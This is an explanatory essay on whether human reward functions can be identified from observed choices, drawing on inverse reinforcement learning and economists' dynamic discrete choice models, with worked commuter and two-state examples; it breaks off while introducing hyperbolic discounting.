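# Identifying human reward functions from observed choices in changing populations

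## Rewards, choices and what identification means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what people want from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead infers the reward function from recorded behaviour. Economists study the same problem and call it dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples of people who want to infer rewards they cannot observe: a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health researcher asking how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer who wants a car to drive as an expert does.

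Inferring people's reward functions from their choices is difficult for two reasons. Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so even a perfect record of choices may not show which one produced it. The population and its circumstances also change during observation, as people arrive and leave, tastes shift, and prices and roads change.

The problem was studied before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance measures under which a given control law, meaning a fixed rule for steering a machine, would be the best possible. He found the answer for linear systems with one control and quadratic losses. In 1987 the economist John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's statistical model of one-off choices to choices with consequences over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice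 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this line of work together with its machine-learning counterpart, which dates from 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell began, much as Kalman had, by describing the whole set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal.

### A commuter's mornings

Both fields use the Markov decision process, and a small invented example has all its parts. Each morning, a commuter's fuel tank is either full or low. These are the two *states*. Her two *actions* are driving and taking the train. If she drives on a full tank, the tank is low the next morning with probability one half. If she drives on a low tank, she has to refuel, and the tank is full the next morning. If she takes the train, the tank stays as it was. These are the *transition probabilities*, written p(s′ |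 s, a) for the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that tomorrow's tank depends only on today's state and action.

Her *reward function* r(s, a) measures how much she values taking action a in state s. Her *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability that she takes action a in state s.

| Tank | Action | Reward | Tank next morning | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | drive | 2 | full or low, evenly | 60% |
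| full | train | 1 | full | 40% |
| low | drive, stopping for fuel | 0 | full | 55% |
| low | train | 1 | low | 45% |

An observer can fill in every column except the one headed "Reward".

The low-tank rows look odd. Stopping for fuel is worth 0 to her and the train is worth 1, yet she drives on most low-tank mornings. The reason is tomorrow. A *discount factor* β, here 0.9, is the weight she gives to a reward one day off, relative to the same reward today. Her *value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward she can expect from state s onwards, and the value of a particular action adds today's reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

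Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

For this commuter, a full tank is worth 1.31 more than a low one. Driving on a low-tank morning lowers her reward by 1 today but adds 0.9 × 1.31 = 1.18 from tomorrow on, a net advantage of 0.18. Anyone who inferred her rewards directly from her choices would wrongly conclude that she enjoys going to the petrol station. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of the field.

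An advantage of 0.18 gives 55% only under some rule that turns values into probabilities. Such a rule is a *behavioural model*. An exact optimiser would drive every time. The usual alternative is *softmax choice*, also known as logit, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised choice:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), summing over all actions b.

The number σ is the *temperature*. Rearranging the formula for any two actions a and b shows what it measures, namely how large a difference in value goes with a given tilt in behaviour:

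σ = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / log[π(a | s)/π(b | s)].

If one action is better than its only alternative by 1, the commuter picks it 73% of the time at σ = 1, 88% at σ = 0.5 and 62% at σ = 2. As σ falls towards zero, she approaches always picking the better action, and as σ grows, her choice approaches a coin toss. The table uses σ = 1, which is partly a choice of units, since doubling the temperature σ and all the rewards together leaves every probability unchanged.

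There are two accounts of why someone would choose this way. Economists say the commuter always takes the better option, but has private reasons on the day (rain, a heavy bag) that the observer cannot see. In machine learning, the common account is that she values some randomness in her policy for its own sake, or behaves as if she did. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts lead to the same value for every action and the same policy, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them. In the economists' account, V also includes the average benefit of being able to act on those private reasons.

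### Too little data, or the wrong question for the data

Suppose an observer watches the commuter on 100 full-tank mornings. Her true probability of driving is 60%, but the observed share will typically miss that by about five percentage points. After 10,000 such mornings, the typical miss is half a point. This is a problem of *estimation*, and more observations reduce it. Cao and colleagues explain that if the observer counts how often the commuter takes each action in each state, the shares converge on her policy, provided every state keeps recurring. The same kind of counting recovers the transition probabilities. Softmax choosers make this possible because they take every action occasionally, so the observer eventually sees where each one leads.

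Suppose the observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities exactly, and also knows β, σ and the softmax rule. *Identification* is the question of whether only one reward function fits. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. For rewards, researchers usually settle for uniqueness up to a constant, since adding the same number to every reward doesn't change behaviour. When more than one reward function fits, the *identified set* contains all those that fit equally well.

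The commuter's identified set contains more than one reward function. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always take the logarithm of each choice probability and call it a reward. For the four rows of the table, that gives −0.51, −0.92, −0.61 and −0.79. With these rewards, both tank states have a value of zero, so the future does not affect any decision, and the softmax formula returns exactly the original 60, 40, 55 and 45%. But in this version the commuter likes driving on a low tank 0.18 more than the train, when in truth she likes it 1 less. Observing more mornings would not distinguish the two reward functions. Rewards that differ in this way are related by potential shaping, the addition of a term built from an arbitrary function of the state.

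### Why a perfect description of behaviour is not enough

If both reward functions reproduce the commuter's behaviour exactly, an employer planning next month's parking could use either one, or ignore rewards and use the percentages.

That works until circumstances change. Suppose the employer starts paying for a service that fills every car overnight. The commuter's tank is now full every morning, whatever she did the day before, so only today's rewards matter. Under her true rewards, driving has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1, and she will drive on 73% of mornings. Under the logarithmic rewards, the advantage is −0.51 + 0.92 = 0.41, which gives a prediction of 60%, the same as carrying the old percentage forward. No amount of past data could distinguish the two reward functions, yet their predictions for next month differ by 13 percentage points. A prediction about behaviour in circumstances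 that nobody has yet observed is called a *counterfactual prediction*.

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in 1976. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he attacked the practice of fitting equations to past economic behaviour and then using them to simulate new government policies. He argued that the equations summarise decision rules, which people choose to suit the circumstances they expect. A new policy changes those circumstances and therefore the rules, so the fitted equations stop holding just when they are needed to predict the policy's effects.

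Lucas's best numerical example is the investment tax credit, a tax reduction for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates had assumed that firms regard any credit as permanent. Lucas compared a permanent credit with a frequent but short-lived one, which gives firms a reason to buy while it is available. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, the short-lived credit changes desired capital about seven times as much as the permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas warned that the exact figures depend on his assumption that firms adjust fully within a year, but his argument doesn't depend on those figures. The same tax cut has a different effect when firms expect a different future, and an equation fitted under one set of expectations can't show what the effect would be under another.

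A Danish example from Rawat and Rust shows why it is useful to know the reward itself. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore used car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to infer their preferences, then computed how the same owners would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. The reliability of this finding depends on how accurately the preferences were inferred.

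Lucas granted that models with no account of preferences forecast the next few quarters well and would probably improve. But he denied that their success was evidence about the effects of a new policy.

The commuter's rewards are useful for predicting her response to the fuel service only if she keeps them when the service starts, a premise that matters a good deal when populations change. Lucas drops the assumption that decision rules are stable and relies instead on the stability of what underlies them. In his model of how output responds to prices, one parameter reflects technology and people's willingness to work more now and less later. He writes that one would expect this parameter to be reasonably stable over time, but he does not test whether it is.

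### Four things that can change

Suppose a survey finds that in one year commuters drive on 60% of the mornings when their tank is full, and in the next year on 73%. At least four different histories could produce these figures.

The *circumstances* may have changed because the overnight fuel service has started, as above. Or only the commuter's *beliefs* may have changed. She has heard that the service starts tonight and keeps expecting it, though it doesn't exist, and since she acts on the future she expects, she also drives 73% of the time. Or her *reward function* may have changed, so that driving on a full tank is now worth about 2.9 to her instead of 2. A change over time in the reward functions of the same people is called *reward drift*. Finally, there may have been a *composition change*, in which the mix of people changes but each individual behaves as before. The average comes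 to 73% if newcomers who drive on nine in ten full-tank mornings account for a little over two fifths of the second year's mornings.

More detailed data helps somewhat. On low-tank mornings, the commuter with the false belief would drive only 27% of the time, because she sees no point in stopping for fuel, while the one with the new taste for driving would drive 67% of the time. But an analyst who is free to adjust both driving rewards can reproduce any pair of percentages, including the pair that the false belief produces. The analyst therefore can't tell which explanation is correct without some outside knowledge of beliefs.

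Because an observer has to hold something fixed to infer the rest, the usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what follows their actions match the actual probabilities. The observer can then measure those beliefs by counting outcomes. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and they describe a study by Anderson and colleagues that instead fixes the reward and infers beliefs, using where professional tennis players aim their serves. The reward there is hardly in doubt, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers can use the serves as evidence of what the players believe.

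Economic forecasters were dealing with drift in their equations well before Lucas explained it. They refitted the equations often, adjusted them to recent errors and made little use of data from before 1947, which makes sense only if the underlying relationships change over time. Lucas attributed part of this change to people adapting their decision rules to a changing world, but conceded in a footnote that some of it had other sources, such as new technology. Drift in behaviour is easy to find, but further argument is needed to show that it reflects drift in rewards.

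### What kind of record

How far that argument goes depends on the data. The most informative data follow the same individuals over time. Rawat and Rust write them as one trajectory per person, a sequence of states and actions. *Repeated cross-sections* record the state and action of each person sampled, but sample different people on each occasion. *Population totals* are even less informative. The commuter in the table drives on about 58% of mornings in the long run, so a counter at the office car park that logged thousands of people like her would show 58%. It would show the same figure for people who ignore their fuel gauge and drive 58% of the time. Distributions over a whole population are also used in mean field games, models in which each person responds only to the distribution of the others.

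An example without the fuel tanks shows what following individuals adds. Two towns have 100 commuters each, and in both, 60 people drive on Monday and 60 on Tuesday. In the first town, the same 60 people drive every day and the other 40 never do. In the second, each commuter makes a new choice each morning, driving with probability 0.6. The totals and cross-sections are the same in both towns. Only a record that follows individuals shows that 60 people drove on both days in the first town and about 36 in the second.

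Many IRL methods discard this information before inference begins. Kang's set-up, which is standard, stores the data as separate steps (a state, an action, the next state) and treats them all as coming from one expert with one policy. Applied to the town of habitual drivers, it would infer the rewards of a commuter who drives three days in five, even though nobody in the town does that.

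## What one person's behaviour leaves undetermined

The easiest case for an observer is a single person whose rewards and circumstances never change. If the observer knows her policy and the transition probabilities exactly, the set of reward functions that fit her behaviour depends on whether she always takes the best action or chooses by softmax.

### People who always take the best action

If every action in every state has a reward of 5, no action is better than any other, so anything a person does is optimal. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour, which Cao and colleagues describe as a pathological case. An observer can rule it out by assuming that someone who is indifferent between two actions takes each of them some of the time, but many other reward functions would still fit the person's behaviour.

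A small example shows what a person's choices leave undetermined about her rewards. Each day she is in state 0 or state 1, and she can stay or switch. Both actions always work, and her discount factor β is 0.9. She switches whenever she is in state 0 and stays whenever she is in state 1. A reward of 0 for these two choices and −1 for the two she never makes would explain this, but so would −0.01 or −1,000 in place of −1. Her choices show that the actions she rejects are worse than the alternatives, but not how much worse. They don't determine the scale of the rewards either, since multiplying all the rewards by 50 doesn't change which action is best.

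Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the whole identified set for such a person. When rewards depend only on the state and the action, every reward function that fits has the form

r(s, a) = v(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − c(s, a), summing over next states s′.

The observer can choose any number v(s) as the value of being in state s. The penalty c(s, a) is zero for each action the person takes in that state, and can be any positive number for each action she never takes there.

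In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell describe a set of this kind and then choose from it. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, their method selects the reward function that separates the observed policy as much as possible from the alternatives. This gives the observer a usable answer, but there is no obvious reason why a person's actual rewards should make her best action stand out as much as possible.

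### The theorem for softmax choice

Softmax choosers sometimes take the worse action, and how often they do so shows how much worse it is. At a temperature σ of 1, an action that someone takes a quarter as often as its only alternative is worth 1.39 less to her, because log 4 = 1.39. The penalties are therefore no longer free, and c(s, a) has to equal −σ log π(a | s). The state values are still free. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π in which every action has some probability, and for any function v of the state, exactly one reward function makes π her softmax policy and v her value function:

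r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

One half of the argument shows, by rearrangement, that every reward function that fits has this form. Under softmax choice, σ log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the value of the action minus the value of the state. Q(s, a) is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting this and solving for the reward gives the formula with V in place of v.

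We still have to show that any choice of v gives rewards that produce the observed policy. Suppose we choose any v and compute the rewards from the formula, and let V be the value function of a person who has those rewards. Substituting the rewards into the equation for V shows that the gap V − v in each state is a kind of average of β times the gaps in the states she could be in tomorrow. If the largest gap g were positive, it would be an average of numbers no larger than βg, which is impossible because β is less than 1. The same argument applied to the smallest gap rules out negative gaps. All the gaps are therefore zero, so V equals v and the softmax formula returns the observed policy.

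The logarithmic rewards that fitted the commuter's behaviour come from setting v to zero in both states. Her true rewards come from setting v to about 19.2 for a full tank and 17.9 for a low one.

If she chooses by softmax and the observer knows σ, her choices do determine the scale of her rewards, because doubling an advantage would make her take the better action noticeably more often. All of this extra information comes from the exact pattern of her mistakes, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that they follow the softmax rule.

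### One policy, two sets of rewards

Now let the person with two states choose by softmax, with σ = 1. She switches out of state 0 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 1 with probability 0.7. The formula gives these rewards for two choices of v:

| State | Action | Observed probability | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| 0 | switch | 0.8 | −0.223 | −9.223 |
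| 1 | stay | 0.7 | −0.357 | 0.643 |
| 1 | switch | 0.3 | −1.204 | 8.796 |

For example, the reward for switching out of state 0 is log 0.8 + 0 − 0.9 × 10 ≈ −9.223, where 0 is the value of state 0 and 10 is the value of state 1.

The *level* and *tilted* rewards would describe very different people, but they produce identical behaviour. With the level rewards, from v = (0, 0), she mildly prefers switching in state 0 and staying in state 1. With the tilted rewards, from v = (0, 10), she hates leaving state 0 and loves leaving state 1.

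They do so because the differences cancel over time. Under the tilted rewards, switching out of state 0 lowers her reward by 9. If she switches back the next day, she gains an extra 10, which is worth 9 today. If she stays in state 1 forever, she gains an extra 1 every day from tomorrow, which is also worth 9 today. Whatever she does, the extra rewards, valued today, add up to v for her starting state, which she can't change.

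The cancellation depends on how much weight she gives to the future. If she ignored the future, she would switch out of state 0 with probability 0.80 under the level rewards and 0.0005 under the tilted rewards. Even if her discount factor fell only from 0.9 to 0.8, the predictions would differ. The probability would still be 0.80 under the level rewards, but 0.62 under the tilted ones.

Some IRL methods fix v implicitly. In maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, the probability of a sequence of actions grows with the exponential of its total reward. Cao and colleagues argue that this is comparable to assuming that every state has the same value, which treats the person as if she were myopic. For the person in the table, that assumption selects the level rewards.

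### Counting the free numbers

Economists found the same ambiguity by counting. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, credit the result to John Rust (1994) and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). With two states and two actions, there are four rewards to find, one for each action in each state. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the observer learns only one number per state, or two in all, which is two fewer than needed. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 rewards but only 400 observed numbers. The shortfall is always one number per state, however many actions there are.

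One of those numbers doesn't matter, because adding 10 to v in every state just adds the same amount, 10 − 9 = 1, to every reward. For the person with two states, the number that matters is the difference v(1) − v(0). Her behaviour gives no information about this difference, but data from a second, sufficiently different environment can reveal it.

Economists usually treat the reward for one chosen action in every state, rather than v, as the free quantity. The two approaches are equivalent, because an observer who knew the reward for staying in both states could solve the formula for v and then use v to find the rewards for switching.

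In machine learning, the free term is called potential shaping, and it accounts for the difference between the commuter's true rewards and the logarithmic ones. Programmers sometimes add hints to a reward function so that a computer learns faster, but the hints must not change which behaviour is best. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed that adding βΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every Markov decision process. Setting Φ to −v gives the free term in the theorem. Shaping is the whole ambiguity for softmax choosers whose rewards depend on the state and the action, but only part of it for exact optimisers, because the penalties are free as well.

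### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

An observer who can't find the true reward function may not need it. Skalse and colleagues propose testing whether every reward function in the identified set leads to the same result for the intended purpose. If so, any of them will do. If not, the result depends on which one the analyst happened to choose.

Applied to a softmax chooser whose σ, β and transition probabilities the observer knows, the test gives the following answers.

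| Use of the inferred reward | Do all rewards that fit give the same result? |
|---|---|
| Imitating her in the same setting | Yes |
| Finding the best policy in the same setting | Yes |
| Predicting her response to a payment of known size | Yes |
| Predicting her response when an action is withdrawn | Yes, if the other actions still lead where they did |
| Predicting her response to a percentage change in one action's reward | No |
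| Predicting her response to new transitions or a new discount factor | Only in special cases |
| Measuring her gain from a payment of known size | Yes |
| Comparing how well off she is in two states | No |

Imitation needs only the policy. The second row covers someone who wants a machine to do her task without her mistakes. A planner that always takes the best action would switch out of state 0 and stay in state 1 under both the level and the tilted rewards. Skalse and colleagues find that many common kinds of data are enough for this purpose as long as the setting stays fixed.

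The remaining predictions come from Kalouptsidi and colleagues, and they differ in whether the shaping term still cancels. Suppose someone pays her 1, in units of reward, each time she stays in state 0. The payment adds to her old rewards and doesn't change the shaping term, so both sets of rewards give the same prediction, a fall in switching out of state 0 from 80% to 52%. Real examples include tuition subsidies, payments for scrapping old cars and bonuses for teachers. For this result to apply, the analyst must be able to state the size of the payment in units of reward without first estimating the person's rewards.

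Percentage changes are different, because they scale the shaping term in only one place. Suppose switching out of state 0 becomes 10% less unpleasant. Under the level rewards, −0.223 becomes −0.201, and the predicted probability of switching stays at 80%. Under the tilted rewards, −9.223 becomes −8.301, and the predicted probability rises to 85%.

One of the best-known applications in the field is Rust's 1987 study of when a bus operator replaces engines. Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at any mileage and set the running cost of a new engine to zero. He then varied the replacement cost to estimate how demand for engines depends on it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost rises by a percentage, as it might when mechanics' wages go up, the operator's past behaviour does not determine the response, so the prediction depends partly on Rust's two assumptions. Past behaviour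 does determine the response if the cost rises by an amount fixed in advance.

Economists also ask what one group would do with another group's preferences, such as how women born in 1955 would behave with those of a later generation. The answer is identifiable only if the analyst swaps the rewards of all actions. In that case, it is identifiable when both groups face the same transitions, and otherwise only under a restrictive condition on those transitions.

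### New transitions

The shaping result of 1999 holds in every decision process, but shaping can still spoil a prediction about new transitions if the observer writes the reward as r(s, a). A shaping term that depends on where the person actually lands cancels whatever the transitions are. The reward r(s, a) does not depend on where she lands, so the shaping term inside it is an average over the old transitions. Suppose the switch out of state 0 breaks, so that she presses it and stays where she is. A term that depended on where she landed would subtract nothing, since she never reaches state 1, but the tilted rewards still subtract 9.

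The problem remains even if rewards can depend on the next state, because the commuter's behaviour shows only the average reward over possible next states. Her reward for driving on a full tank might be 2 whatever happens, or it might be 4 if the tank is still full the next morning and 0 if it isn't. The tank is still full half the time, so both average 2. If she buys a more efficient car and the tank stays full nine times in ten, the average stays at 2 in the first case but rises to 3.6 in the second.

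Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the old and new transitions differ even slightly for some state and action, then for any average value one chooses, some reward function fits all the old data and has that average there under the new transitions. The proof relies on rewards that may depend on the next state. If they can't, only the one free number per state remains, but that still makes most predictions about new transitions unidentifiable, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues confirm.

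Applied economists can partly avoid this problem by assuming a form for the reward. If fuel prices vary regardless of what the commuter does, and each extra penny lowers her reward from driving by the same amount, the observer can recover that amount from how her driving responds to prices. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, with enough such variation, predictions about a change in how prices move, such as greater volatility, are identifiable. Her fixed dislike of stopping for fuel remains unidentifiable. Most published predictions about volatile markets are of the identifiable kind, so the general result does not rule them out if the assumed form of the reward is right. Her choices under the old prices provide only a limited check on that form.

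### Comparing how well off people are

Judging a person's welfare can require more information than predicting her choices. By the theorem, v, which measures how well off she is, can be any function of the state. The level rewards make her equally well off in both states. The tilted rewards make her better off by 10 in state 1, and v = (10, 0) would make her worse off by 10 there. All three fit her choices, so an observer cannot learn from them which state is better for her, even though she leaves state 0 four times out of five.

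Some changes in welfare can still be identified. Under every reward function that fits her choices, the payment of 1 for staying in state 0 is worth 1.31 to her if she starts in state 0 and 0.98 if she starts in state 1. The unknown v is part of her welfare both with and without the payment, so it cancels when we take the difference.

A percentage change in value depends on where the scale puts zero. A gain of 0.98 is about 10% if the value of state 1 was 10, and about 1% if it was 100. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, compares this with warming from 1°C to 11°C, which is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins. Gao's general rule for economic models is that a quantity can be identifiable only if it is the same in all versions of the model that the analyst cannot tell apart. Skalse and colleagues proposed a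 similar test for machine learning.

### Setting one action's reward to zero

Many economists avoid the ambiguity by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state, which they call a *normalisation*. This supplies exactly one number per state, and the data then determine all the other rewards.

Setting the reward for taking the train to zero is harmless in a one-off choice if only the difference between driving and taking the train matters. When choices are made over time, it adds a real assumption, that taking the train has the same reward in every state. Whether that constant reward is 0 or 7 makes no difference.

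Two models can fit the commuter's past behaviour perfectly but give different predictions for what she will do once her employer starts filling every tank overnight. Her true reward for taking the train is 1 whether her tank is full or low, and her true reward for driving is 2 on a full tank and 0 on a low one. One analyst sets the train's reward to zero and infers rewards of 1 and −1 for driving on a full and a low tank, each exactly 1 below the truth. This analyst correctly predicts that she will drive on 73% of mornings after the change. Another analyst, with the same data, sets the reward for driving to zero at both tank levels. This removes the true difference between driving on a full and a low tank, so to fit the data the analyst has to set the train's reward to −0.38 on a full tank and −0.24 on a low one, and wrongly predicts that she will drive on 59% of mornings.

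Studies of firms entering and leaving a market have the same problem. A firm pays an entry cost, pays fixed costs while it operates and recovers a scrap value when it leaves, and researchers usually set one of the three to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider what this does to predictions about a subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost. If fixed costs are set to zero, staying in the market looks very profitable, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values have to be too high to explain why firms don't all enter and stay. The subsidy is then too large as well, and the model predicts too much entry and exit. If the scrap value is set to zero, entering looks less attractive than it is, so the estimated entry cost has to be low or even negative to explain why firms enter. If the estimate is −5, a 10% reduction changes it to −4.5, so the subsidy makes entry less attractive in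 the model and its predicted effect can be in the wrong direction.

Occasionally there is outside evidence on v itself. Paul Scott's 2013 study of American farmland modelled owners who decide each year whether to plant crops, and set some of the costs of changing land use to zero because better figures were not available. Kalouptsidi and colleagues later added farmland sale prices. If buyers pay what a field is worth to its owner, these prices measure the value function, which behaviour alone does not determine. The researchers used the prices to reject Scott's zeros, then compared predictions with and without the zeros. Both models predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but their predicted responses to a higher cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause, had opposite signs.

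The farmland study is good evidence that the problem matters in practice, though it relies on its own assumptions about how land markets work. Such data are also rare, which *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) gives as one reason economists keep using the zero normalisation despite its known effects on predictions.

### Reporting a range

An analyst with no outside evidence can still report every answer that fits the data. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues compute the range of predictions consistent with the data, then narrow it by adding mild assumptions one at a time.

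For the person with two states, the data alone allow any probability between 0% and 100% that she would switch out of state 0 if she ignored the future. Suppose the analyst has reason to believe that, in each state, her immediate reward for switching is at least as high as for staying. Then v(1) − v(0) must lie between 0.94 and 1.54, and the probability between 50% and 63%. This assumption rules out both the level and the tilted rewards.

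The opposite assumption, that she likes staying at least as much as switching in both states, is impossible. The immediate advantage of switching is 1.39 − 0.9[v(1) − v(0)] in state 0 and −0.85 + 0.9[v(1) − v(0)] in state 1. These add up to 0.54 for any v. Her behaviour does not determine how this total is split between the two states, but because the total is positive, at least one of the advantages must be positive.

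## Choosing a model of how people decide

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the rule that turns a person's rewards into choices. A real observer has to infer both the rule and the rewards from the same choices, and the choices alone aren't enough to identify both.

Suppose a man takes the stairs at work every morning, even though the lift works. He might prefer the stairs and do what he likes best, hate them and always do what he likes least, or have no preference and just follow a rule of taking the stairs. His behaviour is consistent with all three explanations, even though the second is absurd.

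Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the same problem arises with any behaviour. They call the behavioural model a *planner* and show that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner returns the observed policy whatever the rewards are. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the observer limits which planners are possible.

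The three explanations of the man on the stairs work for anyone who always takes the same action in the same state:

| Planner | Reward for the actions he takes | Reward for all other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Follows the observed policy and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 |

The same reversal applies to more sophisticated explanations. A person who looks far ahead and maximises R acts identically to one who looks just as far ahead and minimises −R. Observing people in a second environment can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it can't distinguish these two people, because they behave alike in every environment.

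This makes it risky to act on someone's behalf. Suppose a helper has to choose between two actions for the man, each with a reward somewhere between −1 and 1. The wrong choice can lower his reward by 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result: whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

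### Why simplicity does not settle it

One could reply that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function.

The three pairs in the table are almost as simple as any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour. The shortest program that writes out a fitting pair needs only one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three pairs. If the original program has a million characters and the extra instructions have 200, no fitting pair can have a program more than 200 characters shorter than the programs for those three. Reversing the signs of a planner and its rewards also takes very little code, so a sensible account of what someone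 wants and its exact opposite are almost equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the sensible account is longer than the three in the table, because it has to specify how and where people go wrong. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would need to include the size of every such effect. It would also need judgements about what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about those. When researchers asked which choices between certain gambles were rational, participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

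The claim about the three pairs is proven, provided the programming language can express the extra instructions briefly, but the claim that the sensible account is longer is only a conjecture. If people do pursue their wants with an imperfect planner, the shortest program for their behaviour may simulate that process, which would make the sensible account about as short as its rivals. But its opposite would still be almost as short, and which of the two is shorter could depend on the programming language.

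### What an observer can reasonably assume

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring what people want. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. The paper calls these *normative assumptions*.

Some assumptions about how people decide are easy to defend. One is that people usually take the option they prefer in a simple, familiar choice whose outcomes they can see. This is enough to rule out the hypothesis that a person always does what he hates. An observer who rejected this assumption would also have to give up most everyday judgements about other people.

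Tasks with known rewards can be used to estimate a person's temperature. Suppose a woman in an experiment chooses an option that pays €2 more than the alternative 73% of the time. Since log(0.73/0.27) is about 1, her temperature in this task is €2. If she drives to work on 88% of mornings and otherwise takes the train, the log odds are about 2, and multiplying by her temperature implies that driving is worth €4 more to her than the train. This is correct only if her temperature is the same when she commutes as in the experiment. If it is €4 when she commutes, driving is worth €8 more.

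Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues tried learning the decision rule and the rewards in separate steps and concluded that this is difficult in practice.

An observer can also ask people what they want. If the woman says that driving is worth €4 more to her, and she drives on 88% of mornings, her temperature is €2. But her answers are behaviour too, so the observer needs a model of how they relate to what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

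The choice of planner also affects what counts as a change in someone's wants. Suppose a man starts buying a drink after seeing a manipulative advertisement. He may still be acting rationally on changed rewards, or his rewards may be the same and the advertisement makes him act against them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model of such cases, both explanations fit everything he does before and after the advertisement. An observer who reports reward drift after an advertising campaign has therefore assumed that the campaign left people's rationality intact.

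### Temperature and the discount factor

Assuming softmax choice rules out the least plausible explanations of people's choices, but the observer can still confuse the temperature σ with the size of the rewards, since doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged. This doesn't affect the ranking of options, but it can make predictions inaccurate.

Suppose the person with two states, who switches out of state 0 with probability 0.8, has rewards measured in euros and a true temperature of €1. An analyst who assumes €2 can fit her behaviour by doubling every reward. The analyst then predicts that paying her €1 each time she stays in state 0 will reduce switching from 80% to 69%, but the payment will actually reduce it to 52%. Observing her response to one such payment would reveal the mistake.

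Her behaviour in one setting doesn't reveal her discount factor either, because for every β some reward function fits that behaviour. Suppose β is really 0.9 but the analyst assumes 0.8. The analyst can still fit her behaviour perfectly, for example with the reward function given by v = (0, −20). In state 0, her reward is then 15.8 for switching and −1.6 for staying. In state 1, it is −21.2 for switching and −4.4 for staying.

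If a machine plans for her with these rewards and the correct discount factor of 0.9, it will stay in state 0 and leave state 1, the opposite of what she usually does. The shaping term in the rewards cancels over time only if the discount factor is 0.8. At 0.9, a tenth of v remains each time she lands in a state, so landing in state 1 carries an extra penalty of 2. A softmax planner that also used 0.8 would reproduce her behaviour exactly, so the analyst's mistake can go unnoticed until someone combines the rewards with a better estimate of β.

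### People whose plans change with time

A single discount factor also implies that each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive evidence that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

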